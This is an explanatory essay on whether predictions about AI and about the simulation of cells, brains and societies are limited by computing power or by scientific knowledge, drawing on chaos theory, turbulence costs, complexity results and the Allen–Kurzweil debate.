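# Is the prediction of AI's future limited by computing power or by scientific knowledge?

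## What a simulation needs and what can limit it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) cover questions such as when machines will be able to do a certain job and how they will affect wages, laws and elections. People disagree about what would improve these forecasts. Some think the limit is computing power, and that a large enough computer could run a model of a cell, a brain or even a society forward in time and show what will happen. Others think computers are already good enough but the science is missing, since nobody can list all the interactions that a faithful model of a cell, let alone a society, would have to contain. Still others think some outcomes will stay unpredictable whatever anyone computes or learns.

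The disagreement often comes up in arguments about other subjects. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist complains about discussions in which a superintelligence draws impossible conclusions from almost no data because it processes so much so quickly. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, has a related complaint about medicine. Clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug, and Teslo argues that nothing can replace the human data they produce. Part of that delay comes from regulation and cost, which are not computing problems and not quite scientific ones either.

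### Three questions that go by one name

"Predicting the future of AI" can mean at least three things. One is predicting when AI will reach a given ability, such as doing a good researcher's job without help. People mostly do this by extending trends, and hardly anyone tries to simulate the process in detail.

The question can also be about whether an advanced AI could use simulation to work out how a cell, a brain or a society behaves, where scientists now have to do experiments. Biologists are already working on a version of this for cells. *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on an annual competition that the Arc Institute, a research organisation, runs to advance the science behind a virtual cell.

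Or it can be a question about consequences: how will a world that contains such AI unfold?

The answers affect one another. If simulation could replace years of laboratory work, research would speed up and the timing forecasts would change. But answering one question well doesn't mean we can answer the others. A perfect virtual cell wouldn't help forecast an election, and someone could guess the right year for a new AI ability without knowing how people will use it.

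### The four needs

A simulation is a model run forward in time to reproduce what a system does. Suppose a traffic office wants to know at seven in the morning how long the motorway drive into town will take at eight. Its simulation needs a model structure, which is the set of rules for how drivers accelerate, brake, change lanes, choose routes and interact. It needs parameter values, the numbers inside the rules, such as a typical reaction time. It needs the initial state, which is where the cars are at seven and how fast they are going. It also needs enough computing power to finish before eight.

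If the office has too little computing power, it must take coarser time steps or leave things out, which adds numerical error, or the answer arrives too late to use. With a poor initial state, the simulation applies the right rules from the wrong starting point. Poor parameter values make simulated drivers brake too late, so jams form in the wrong places. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of automated research, has almost the same list but adds boundary conditions to the initial state. These describe whatever crosses the edge of the simulated region, such as cars that join from side roads.

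Wrong or missing rules cause structural error, which better measurement of the initial state does not remove. In Braess's paradox, for example, a new road makes everybody's journey slower. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, trace this effect to the way drivers' decisions combine with the layout of the network. A simulation whose drivers always keep to their old routes will never show it, however accurate the traffic data.

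Sometimes the hard part is measuring the initial state. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) describes the study of a white blood cell as it chases bacteria. Biologists' best method measures 20,000 variables, but only once, because it kills the cell. No existing instrument can measure a cell's state quickly and broadly without killing it.

Structural error can also be hard to detect. Modellers usually calibrate a model by tuning uncertain parameters until its output matches observations, and the tuned values can compensate for a missing rule. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) works through a small example that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan published in 2014. A machine's true output for an input x is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below a straight line as x grows. The model is a straight line, θx, which nearly matches the true output for small x when θ has its true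 value of 0.65. Fitting the line to inputs between 0.2 and 4 instead gives a slope of about 0.57. Over the upper half of that range the fitted line stays within 5 per cent of the true output, but at x = 10 it is about 30 per cent too high.

More data of the same kind would only make the modeller more confident in the wrong slope. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) gives a toy example of the same problem, in which the parameter estimates were biased and overconfident when the fit did not account for a flaw in the model.

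Fidelity, meaning how closely a simulation matches the real system on the quantities one wants to predict, therefore has to include new conditions. A match on old data may be weak evidence of it. The test case in *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) is an oscillator, in effect a weight on a spring, that obeys a simple law except within one band of its motion, where an extra stiffening term applies. Measurements taken only outside the band would show no error in the simple law. Similarly, a motorway model checked only in dry weather could be wrong about icy roads without its makers knowing.

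### Simulation, emulation and coarse-graining

Suppose the traffic office has two programs. One uses patterns from ten years of records to simulate how travel times change from minute to minute, without representing any cars. The other simulates individual cars whose drivers react to brake lights ahead. Both are simulations, but the second is also an emulation because it reproduces traffic through the same internal causes as real traffic, at a stated level of detail. Here, that level includes drivers but not their nerve cells.

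Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation*. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. They also measure faithfulness separately, which seems right because an emulation can still be inaccurate. On an ordinary day, the office's statistical program may well predict traffic better than the car-by-car program, but the car-by-car program has the advantage when somebody closes a lane, because it models the right causes.

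(Statisticians use a confusingly similar word for nearly the opposite thing. In *Screening the Discrepancy Function of a Computer Model* (2021), as in much of that literature, an "emulator" is a fast statistical stand-in for a slow simulation.)

The office's third option is to ignore individual cars and track only the number of cars per kilometre and their average speed. This is a coarse-grained model, which replaces many small parts with a few summary quantities. It needs far less computing, and whether it loses accuracy depends on how well the modeller chooses those quantities.

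*Predictability*, a review of the physics of forecasting by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, describes a toy atmosphere with 36 large-scale variables arranged around a circle of latitude. Each interacts with ten small variables that are about ten times faster and smaller. The aim is to forecast the large variables without computing the 360 small ones. Dropping the small ones made forecast errors grow faster than they had to, and replacing them with random noise with the right statistics was no better. But a single drag term, proportional to each large variable, made the forecasts as good as the full system allows, at least for errors as big as the features the model still resolved. With the right term, about a tenth of the variables was enough, but the researchers had to run the complete equations first to set the term's strength.

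### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Traffic jams sometimes appear on a busy motorway with no accident and no roadworks. One driver touches the brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels back down the road. Small causes can grow like this in many systems. Where small differences between two states grow exponentially with time, the behaviour is called chaos, and it puts a date on the usefulness of any forecast. As Boffetta and colleagues give it, the formula is

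T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Here T is how long the forecast stays within the tolerated error, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. T is the forecast horizon if the tolerated error is large enough to make the forecast no better than a guess from long-run averages.

Suppose that errors double every two days and start at 1 per cent of the tolerated size. Then λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, the ratio inside the logarithm is 100, and T is a little over 13 days. Each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one doubling time, or two days, so measurements a thousand times more accurate add only about 20 days. Li and Ding (2011), in *Relationship between the predictability limit and initial error in chaotic systems*, found this linear relation between the horizon and the logarithm of the initial error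 in two standard chaotic systems. If errors in a forecast of traffic on a crowded motorway doubled every two minutes, the horizon would be about 13 minutes, and the thousandfold improvement would add about 20 minutes.

The formula assumes, as a simplification, that errors are still small and grow at a steady average rate. In real systems, errors grow faster at some times than at others, and large errors often grow at a different rate from tiny ones. The formula also applies only to predictions of the system's detailed state. The office can't know at 7:00 where a jam will be at 9:40, but it can be fairly sure that traffic will be slower on Monday than on Sunday.

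Errors in a model's rules also shorten how far ahead it can predict. Boffetta and colleagues gave a model of a well-known chaotic system a perfect starting state but changed one parameter by 0.001. After a short while, the error grew as if the starting state had been off by about that much. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability* reports that, in another simple system, small changes to the equations shorten the prediction horizon about as much as small changes to the starting point.

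Some cases are worse. Repeatedly multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by four and keeping only the part after the decimal point produces a chaotic sequence. Boffetta and colleagues show that a suitable change to this rule on just a twelfth of the range makes almost every sequence eventually settle at two thirds. The original and altered rules can produce the same sequence for a long time before that happens.

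### Ignorance and randomness

A forecaster may say "30 per cent" because she lacks facts or because the facts don't exist yet. Hartle, in *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, writes that probabilities in classical physics reflect ignorance, which observation can in principle remove, while in quantum mechanics they are basic. Laplace's all-knowing intelligence, which would compute the whole future from the present state of every particle, belongs to the classical picture.

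Chemists and risk analysts distinguish between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, as does *From Prescriptive to Predictive* (2021). The two aren't always easy to tell apart on the motorway. A driver's sudden braking looks random to the traffic office, but a passenger may have seen the deer that caused it.

Chaos makes it harder to distinguish a lack of knowledge from an intrinsic limit on prediction. A chaotic system can follow fixed rules with no randomness, so that every error in the forecast comes from ignorance. But the precision with which a forecaster must measure the starting state grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, and it soon exceeds what any instrument could supply. For practical purposes this is an intrinsic limit, because neither more computing nor more attainable knowledge removes it.

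Measurement noise can also hide gaps in scientific knowledge. *Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (2022) attempts to separate missing physics from measurement error in the mismatch between a model and the data, and notes that noisy sensors limit how much of the missing physics anyone can recover.

### A test for which limit binds

One can find the limit that matters by comparing how much a forecast would improve with a thousand times more computing power but no new knowledge, and how much it would improve with the missing facts, laws or measurements but no extra computing power. The limit is computing if the extra computing power would help more, and knowledge if the missing information would. If neither would help much, the limit is intrinsic. This reasoning is familiar from economics. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses it in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's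 *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots.

If the traffic office has cameras on only one bridge in ten, a thousand times more computing power would let it test many guesses about the cars it can't see and give a more realistic range of arrival times, but knowing where those cars are would help far more. If it has cameras everywhere but its program takes two hours to simulate one hour of traffic, it needs a faster computer. Neither more cameras nor a faster computer would have helped it predict that a lorry's tyre would burst at ten to eight, although a sensor in the tyre might have.

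The test counts anything a bigger computer could extract from facts already collected, including rules that a learning program finds in old traffic records, as a gain from computing. It compares the sizes of the gains and ignores what it would take to achieve them. A thousandfold increase in computing may take only money and time, while the missing facts may take decades of experiments, so a knowledge limit doesn't by itself show what to fund.

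The result can differ from system to system. Some philosophers and scientists around the London School of Economics have argued that, in general, even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its predictions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after chaos theory's butterfly effect. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that the mathematics doesn't support such a general claim, and that modellers usually find that small changes in structure make little difference. Missing physics, however, can make a large difference. A model that lacked the chemistry on the surface of polar stratospheric clouds would not have produced the ozone hole under any starting conditions, even with a thousand times the computing power. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg conclude that one has to look at the evidence case by case, which is a good reason to have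 a test that applies to one case at a time.

What limits a prediction can also depend on the quantity being predicted. To predict the average speed on next month's Mondays, the traffic office may need little more than good records, but to predict when one particular car will arrive, it needs to know where that car is and what the drivers around it are about to do. Hartle makes a related point about the air in a room. No computer could follow every molecule, but nobody could measure them all either, so the failure matters little. He is interested in the limits on predicting things that are easy to measure but hard to compute.

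The limit changes over time. Once the traffic office has installed the last of its cameras, computing power may replace knowledge as the limit. A faster computer may then make knowledge the limit again, because a simulation that finishes in time can still be wrong. Somebody will notice, for example, that the simulated drivers change lanes in a way that real drivers don't.

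## The view that computing power is the limit

In 1929, when quantum mechanics was about four years old, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists had all the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry. The only trouble, he thought, was that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". Chemists still use quantum mechanics, and they can still solve its equations exactly for only the simplest molecules.

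People who think computing power limits prediction can extend Dirac's argument to larger systems. A cell consists of molecules, a brain consists of cells, and a society consists of people with brains. If physicists know the laws that molecules obey, a large enough computer could start with the molecules and work out how cells, brains and societies behave. Other versions start from hardware or the brain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the growth of hardware to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and several researchers have estimated how much computing a brain would need.

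Hartle calls this kind of obstacle a limit to implementation. Even with precise laws and exact inputs, a prediction can fail because nobody can finish the calculation.

### The cost of an exact quantum state

The quantum state of a particle with two levels, such as an electron whose spin can be up or down, consists of two numbers called amplitudes. Their squared sizes give the probabilities of finding the particle in each level. Two particles have four possible combinations (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), each with its own amplitude. Three particles need eight amplitudes, and n particles need 2^n. Describing each particle separately isn't enough, because quantum particles can have correlations that separate descriptions can't capture.

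For n = 50, that is about 1.1 × 10^15 amplitudes, which would fill 18 million gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. For n = 300, it is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

These figures support the view that computing power is the limit, since the physical laws are already known. But they also suggest that a bigger computer would help little. Each extra particle doubles the memory needed, so a computer with a thousand times the memory could simulate only 60 particles instead of 50.

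Chemists have made progress without computing the whole state, because they usually need only something like the energy that a reaction releases. Dirac himself called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms without too much computation. Chemists have since found many, which work well for a lot of molecules because the electrons' actual state is much simpler than the worst case. But chemists had to discover each of these methods, and a faster computer wouldn't have supplied them automatically.

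A quantum computer would avoid the storage problem because its parts follow quantum rules. Three hundred ideal quantum bits could hold the state of 300 two-level particles. That would raise the computing limit for some problems in chemistry, but not for all problems. *Detailed assessment of calculating drag force with quantum computers* (2024) examined the drag on an object in a moving fluid and concluded that a quantum computer that steps the flow forward in time can't have an exponential advantage, because the equations are nonlinear.

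### The cost of turbulence

Fluid flow is a better example for the view that computing power is the limit. Physicists have had the basic equations of ordinary fluid flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, since the nineteenth century, and more computing power brings useful progress in predicting it.

The computing power needed depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. It equals the fluid's density times the speed of the flow times the size of the object, divided by the fluid's viscosity. It is a few thousand for a spoon in a cup of tea and about ten million for a car on a motorway.

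At high Reynolds numbers (Re) the flow is turbulent. Large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity smooths the smallest away. A direct simulation has to include them all. The ratio between the largest and smallest eddies grows roughly as Re^(3/4), so the number of grid points must grow by the same factor in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in total. The time steps must shrink too, which adds another factor of Re^(3/4), so the total computation grows roughly as Re^3.

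If the Reynolds number rises a hundredfold, the grid must be about 32 times finer in each of the three dimensions, and the simulation must take about 32 times as many steps. The amount of computing therefore rises by a factor of about 32⁴, or about a million.

*Detailed assessment of calculating drag force with quantum computers* puts the practical limit for supercomputers at a Reynolds number of about 10,000. The car's is a thousand times higher, so directly simulating the air around it would need about a billion times more computing. Better programming doesn't change this much. *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem* (2026) gives the computing needed for direct simulation, with optimised grids and algorithms, as growing with the Reynolds number to the power of 2.91. For large-eddy simulation, which computes the bigger eddies and approximates the smallest,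 the exponent is 2.72, so a hundredfold rise in the Reynolds number still requires about 280,000 times more computing. For flow along a channel, *Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2024) reports that the number of operations grows as the fourth power of the friction Reynolds number, which is based on drag at the walls. The first direct simulation of a channel, in 1987, reached a friction Reynolds number of 180.

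Engineers mostly use a coarse-grained model instead, which computes the average flow and adds a rule for how the eddies affect it. This takes far less computation but is less accurate, and the rule is the difficult part. A rule fitted to laboratory flows may fail at the much higher Reynolds numbers of aircraft and ships. *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem* argues that most work on learning such rules from data has aimed at new shapes, although engineers need rules that hold at higher Reynolds numbers at least as much.

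So engineers depend on knowledge they would not need if they had enough computing power. With a billion times more, they could run the equations instead of using the rule.

### A proof that one calculation is hard

A good enough algorithm might avoid some of this computation. For most hard calculations, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, but in November 2026 two AI companies settled the question for an important one.

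Photons are bosons, and identical bosons can't be told apart. Suppose two photons enter a set of half-silvered mirrors and a detector later finds one at each of two exits. The first photon may have gone to the first exit and the second to the second, or the other way round, and the amplitude for the result is the sum of the amplitudes for both possibilities. If the first photon has amplitudes a and b for reaching the first and second exits, and the second photon has amplitudes c and d, the sum is ad + bc. For n photons, the same rule gives the permanent of an n × n matrix of single-photon amplitudes. For identical fermions that don't interact, some terms are subtracted instead of added, so two particles give ad − bc, the determinant.

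Written out in full, the permanent and the determinant of a 50 × 50 matrix each have about 3 × 10^64 terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a laptop can compute it at once. The best known method for the permanent of an n × n matrix takes about 2^n steps, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post about the new result.

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of his conjecture. By this theorem, written VP ≠ VNP, no arithmetic circuit (a calculation that uses only addition, multiplication and constants) can compute the permanent if its size grows as a fixed power of n, such as n^3 or n^10.

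This is about as firm as evidence for a computing limit gets, but it covers less than it may seem to. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is an unspecified constant. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, this minimum doesn't overtake n^3 until n passes about 130 million. The gap between this minimum and the 2^n steps of the best known method leaves plenty of room for a better algorithm. The theorem also concerns exact values, while a physicist might need only an estimate.

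Lance Fortnow adds in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computers. An ordinary program can work with the individual bits of a number, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast program that does this.

A month earlier, OpenAI had disproved the exponential-time hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in logic, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The hypothesis held that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The new algorithm's exponent grows as n log log n / √(log n), only a little more slowly than n, so large puzzles still take a very long time to solve. But researchers had derived the difficulty of many other problems from the hypothesis. After the October result, Aaronson lowered his confidence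 in P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 in response to the VP ≠ VNP result.

A better algorithm adds to our knowledge of how to calculate, but not to our knowledge of the molecule or the river. A computer of unlimited speed would not need it, so it seems fair to count a better algorithm as relief from a computing limit.

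### Does more computing improve predictions in practice?

Estimates of the computing an exact calculation would require don't show how much people gain from the computing they actually buy. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected historical records of computing and performance in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing, and the fit gives the share of the variation in performance that computing statistically explains.

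| Field | Measure | Change with ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% | 104 |
| US weather, 3 days ahead | Error in daily highs and lows | 0.33°F lower | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
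| BP's exploratory offshore wells | Drilling success rate | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

On the Elo scale, a player with a 242-point lead should score about 80 per cent against the weaker opponent. The chess figure agrees with the experience of the engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, who planned their hardware expecting about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. For weather forecasts three to seven days ahead, computing power explains between 73 and 94 per cent of the variation.

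In all five fields, steady improvement took exponential growth in computing. The fitted line for three-day weather forecasts is

error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 log10(computing power in gigaflops)

where a gigaflop is a billion operations a second. A million gigaflops gives an error of about 3°F, which is what American forecasters achieved in 2017. If the line continued, taking off one more degree would need about a thousand times as much computing, and the degree after that would need another thousandfold.

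Predicting further ahead or in finer detail can take much more computing. If each chess player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. A weather model with twice the resolution in three dimensions needs about eight times the computing. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which performance grows as computing raised to some exponent, and found exponents of 0.02 to 0.11. Doubling the computing would improve performance by 1 to 8 per cent. The gains still added up because computing in these fields grew by 38 to 145 per cent a year.

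### How much of the gain belongs to computing

Two quantities that both rise for fifty years will correlate even if neither causes the other. While America's weather computers were becoming more powerful, scientists were also launching satellites, placing instruments and improving their models. The regression has no separate variables for this work, so computing's estimated share includes the effect of any of it that kept pace with computing. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they describe their result as covering computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

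They have two replies. The first is that people in these fields have tested whether more computing helps. The US weather agency, for example, can let a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two and see whether the forecast improves. The second is that the owners of these machines have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which they would hardly have done if the computing had been useless. Both are good reasons to believe that computing helps. But a test like the agency's measures the value of a bit more computing today, not the share of fifty years' improvement that came from computing.

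A stricter statistical test in an appendix to the paper removes the shared upward trend by comparing the change in performance from one data point to the next with the change in computing power. In chess, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power drops from 242 points to 93, and computing power explains only 3 per cent of the variation. It explains 24 per cent in Go, 18 per cent in oil exploration and 95 per cent in protein folding, though the protein folding figure is based on only four comparisons. In weather forecasting, computing power still has a clear effect on three-day forecasts, of about 0.21°F, but no statistically significant effect on forecasts for four to seven days ahead.

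This second test is probably too strict. As Thompson and colleagues point out, it requires the benefit to appear immediately, and modellers may need years to make full use of a new supercomputer. For most of these fields, the true figure presumably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two sets of figures.

Protein folding has the weakest data. The team went through about 200 papers and could extract computing figures for only five programs, two of them versions of AlphaFold, which learned from known protein structures. The programs differed in method as well as in computing. A second appendix offers a fairer comparison because it uses results from a single project, Rosetta@home, that applied more computing to the same task. For the hardest proteins, the appendix's text reports a gain of 3 per cent for ten times the computing, but its table reports a tenth of that, equivalent to 0.3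 points out of 100. Both figures are well below the 6.7 points in the main analysis. Most of the 6.7 points seems to have come from better methods that happened to arrive with bigger computers.

Thompson and colleagues cite an even more direct comparison from chess, an experiment which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors and examined 200 million positions a second. So ordinary computers were powerful enough to beat Kasparov several years before Deep Blue did, but nobody had written a good enough program. Hardware matters too, since old chess programs play much better on new machines. Some of the skill of modern programs also comes from computing power, because programmers improve them by having them play enormous numbers of test games, which would not have been practical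 in 1994.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews several other attempts to separate the effects of better hardware from those of better algorithms. In linear programming, a standard method for problems such as scheduling and transport, better algorithms made solvers 9 times faster and better hardware made them 20 times faster. When some of the variables must be whole numbers, algorithms made solvers 50 times faster and hardware again made them 20 times faster. For logic puzzles like 3-SAT, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran programs from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of puzzles, which suggests that twenty years of software progress helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress.

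Algorithms have improved much more for some problems than for others. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises work by Sherry and Thompson on 113 types of problem. For between 30 and 43 per cent of them, algorithms improved at least as much as hardware did under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips. For about half, algorithms hardly improved. One reason is that for roughly half of the problems in a related dataset, researchers already have an algorithm whose running time grows as slowly as is mathematically possible.

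Evidence on scientific simulation itself is thinner. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) presents records from fusion, combustion and climate simulation in which algorithms brought exponential improvement over long periods. It also warns that this can't go on forever. Once a calculation's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, better algorithms can add little.

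All these studies divide progress between faster machines and faster algorithms. A solver that runs 50 times faster still solves the equations it is given, so none of the studies measures what scientists gained by getting the equations right.

### What the view has to assume

The case that computing power is the limit is strongest where people already know the rules. Chess is the extreme example, since the rules fit on a page and both players can see the whole board. A computer with unlimited power could play perfectly without learning anything else. Predicting how air flows around a car comes close, although the engineer also has to know the car's shape and the wind speed.

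Dirac's claim about chemistry has held up well, with a small exception. He thought relativity would not matter for ordinary chemistry, but it matters for heavy atoms and is the reason gold is yellow. Physicists could account for these effects because Dirac had published the equation for fast-moving electrons in 1928.

The rules must also be usable at the scale of interest, which is a problem for the argument from molecules to societies. A human cell contains about a hundred trillion atoms. Dirac's laws apply to all of them, but nobody can store the exact state of 300 two-level particles, so a biologist can't derive a cell's behaviour from those laws by calculation alone. She needs rules about proteins and membranes. Those rules follow from the physics in principle, but scientists have to find most of them by experiment.

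Someone who thinks computing power is the limit can answer that computers will help find the rules. This does happen, as with the drag term in Boffetta and colleagues' toy model of the atmosphere. Engineers can likewise run direct simulations of turbulence at low Reynolds numbers and use the results to improve models that need less computation. But they must already have the full equations and a case small enough to simulate, and they have to hope that the rule holds in larger cases.

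Nobody has equations like that for human behaviour. To predict how a parliament will respond to AI, a modeller would have to choose rules for how its members think, bargain and change their minds. A computer a thousand times faster would run those rules more quickly, but it wouldn't correct them if they were wrong.

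## The view that unknown science is the limit

Some people think that missing rules are the main problem in the natural sciences as well as in politics. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also funded a large brain-research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. Allen and Greaves (2011) argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that faster hardware would not be enough, because writing the software would require "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

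They doubted that this understanding would arrive on Kurzweil's schedule because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", since closer study keeps revealing more variation. Discoveries also come at irregular intervals. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary of the argument, gives the example of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after heavy use.

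This view has held up poorly as a claim about AI, because companies have built very capable AI without a theory of the brain. But those systems aren't simulations of brains, so their success doesn't show that anyone could simulate a brain, or a cell, without understanding it much better.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues more broadly in The Technium's *Thinkism* against the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone, which he calls thinkism. He imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. The machine could read everything ever written about ageing cells and still not know how they age, because the answer isn't in the literature. It would need experiments, most of which take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than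 today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly expects that people will one day run a simulation of a cell much faster than real time. They will still have to check it against real cells, though, which work at their natural speed.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI). He thinks people who expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence have drawn the wrong conclusions from computer chess, because an accurate simulation of the world needs a lot of real-world data. A chess program can practise against itself because the rules inside the computer are the rules of the game. A program that practised on a simulated economy would get better at running that simulation, which might not be much like the real economy.

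These writers have different targets, but their points fit together into one argument:

1. A faithful simulation must contain every interaction that matters to the prediction.
2. In cells, brains and societies, scientists don't know many of these interactions.
3. Computing can't reveal an interaction that is missing from both the model and the data.
4. So experiments and observations have to reveal it, and they set the pace.

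### Many details average out

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, which collide billions of times a second. An engineer can predict the air's pressure without knowing about any particular collision. When N parts vary independently, the random variation in their total, as a share of that total, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If N is the number of molecules in a litre of air, that share is about six trillionths. A prediction may therefore depend on only a tiny fraction of the interactions that take place. In Boffetta and colleagues' toy model of the atmosphere, one drag term replaced 360 small variables.

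Averaging is a good reply to anyone who thinks a simulation must include everything, but it works only if there are many parts, they vary more or less independently, and nothing amplifies the odd behaviour of one of them. Living things often don't meet these conditions. For example, a change to one of the about three billion letters in the human genome, in a gene for part of the blood protein haemoglobin, causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents.

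A modeller also has to find out which details average out. Boffetta and colleagues had complete equations to check against, but nobody has those for a cell, so a biologist has to use experiments to find out whether she can safely leave out a detail.

### How much is there to learn about a brain?

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen and Greaves in *Kurzweil responds* and complained that Allen didn't seem to have read his 2005 book. In that book, Kurzweil argues for an upper limit on how complicated the brain's design can be.

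Each letter of the genome is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the genome's three billion letters come to about 750 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive and can be compressed. The NESS (2010) quotes Kurzweil's estimate of about 50 million bytes after compression, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* quotes a range of 30 to 100 million from his book. If the design of the brain has to fit into the genome, it is no larger than a big piece of software. Kurzweil also says that a brain region is often simpler than the neurons in it. Regions repeat similar circuits many times, so a scientist who understands one circuit doesn't have to start again with the next.

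A mature brain contains far more information than the genome. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put the genome at 23 million bytes and estimated that describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take a million times as much. He attributed the difference to processes, specified by the genome, that start partly at random and then organise themselves with help from the person's experience.

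The biologist PZ Myers objects in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that the genome is only a starting point, because interactions between cells keep adding information as an embryo grows. Myers and Kurzweil both think that the brain's wiring comes from growth and not from a stored plan, but they disagree about whether a short genome makes the brain easy to work out.

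Myers seems to have the stronger argument. The 50 million bytes are instructions for a cell that already has the machinery to carry them out. To work out what the instructions build, a modeller must also know how proteins fold and how cells signal to each other and move around in an embryo. Similarly, a short computer program is useless to somebody who doesn't know what its commands do. Kurzweil's limit applies to the length of the instructions, but the research needed to interpret them could be much larger.

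Still, the limit counts against the strongest version of the complexity brake, in which every answer raises more questions without end. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists won't discover a million more.

The neurologist Steven Novella, writing in The NESS, gives a more careful version of the brake argument. Some problems get harder with each advance, which can cancel out exponential improvement in the tools. Suppose the power of scientists' tools doubles every two years, and each discovery takes twice as much work as the last. Discoveries then arrive at a steady rate of one every two years. If each discovery takes only 10 per cent more work than the last, they come about seven times as often. The argument therefore depends on how quickly problems get harder, and Allen and Greaves offer no measurements of that. AI Impacts similarly objects that their qualitative argument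 can't show whether brain science will reach a particular point by a particular date.

Understanding might not always be necessary. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. A sound engineer can record a symphony without knowing any harmony, but the recording reproduces only that performance, while a simulation has to show how the orchestra would play a piece it has never played. Allen and Greaves had anticipated Cannon's idea. According to AI Impacts' summary of their argument, even with a good scan, the modeller still needs to know how each scanned part behaves.

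### What computers can find in existing data

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of that position. The model of the solar system lacked an interaction, but that interaction had affected the existing observations of Uranus, so it could be inferred from them by calculation.

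Computers can look for such traces in far more data than Le Verrier could, so existing databases may already contain evidence of a great deal of unknown science. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on structures that biologists had collected over half a century.

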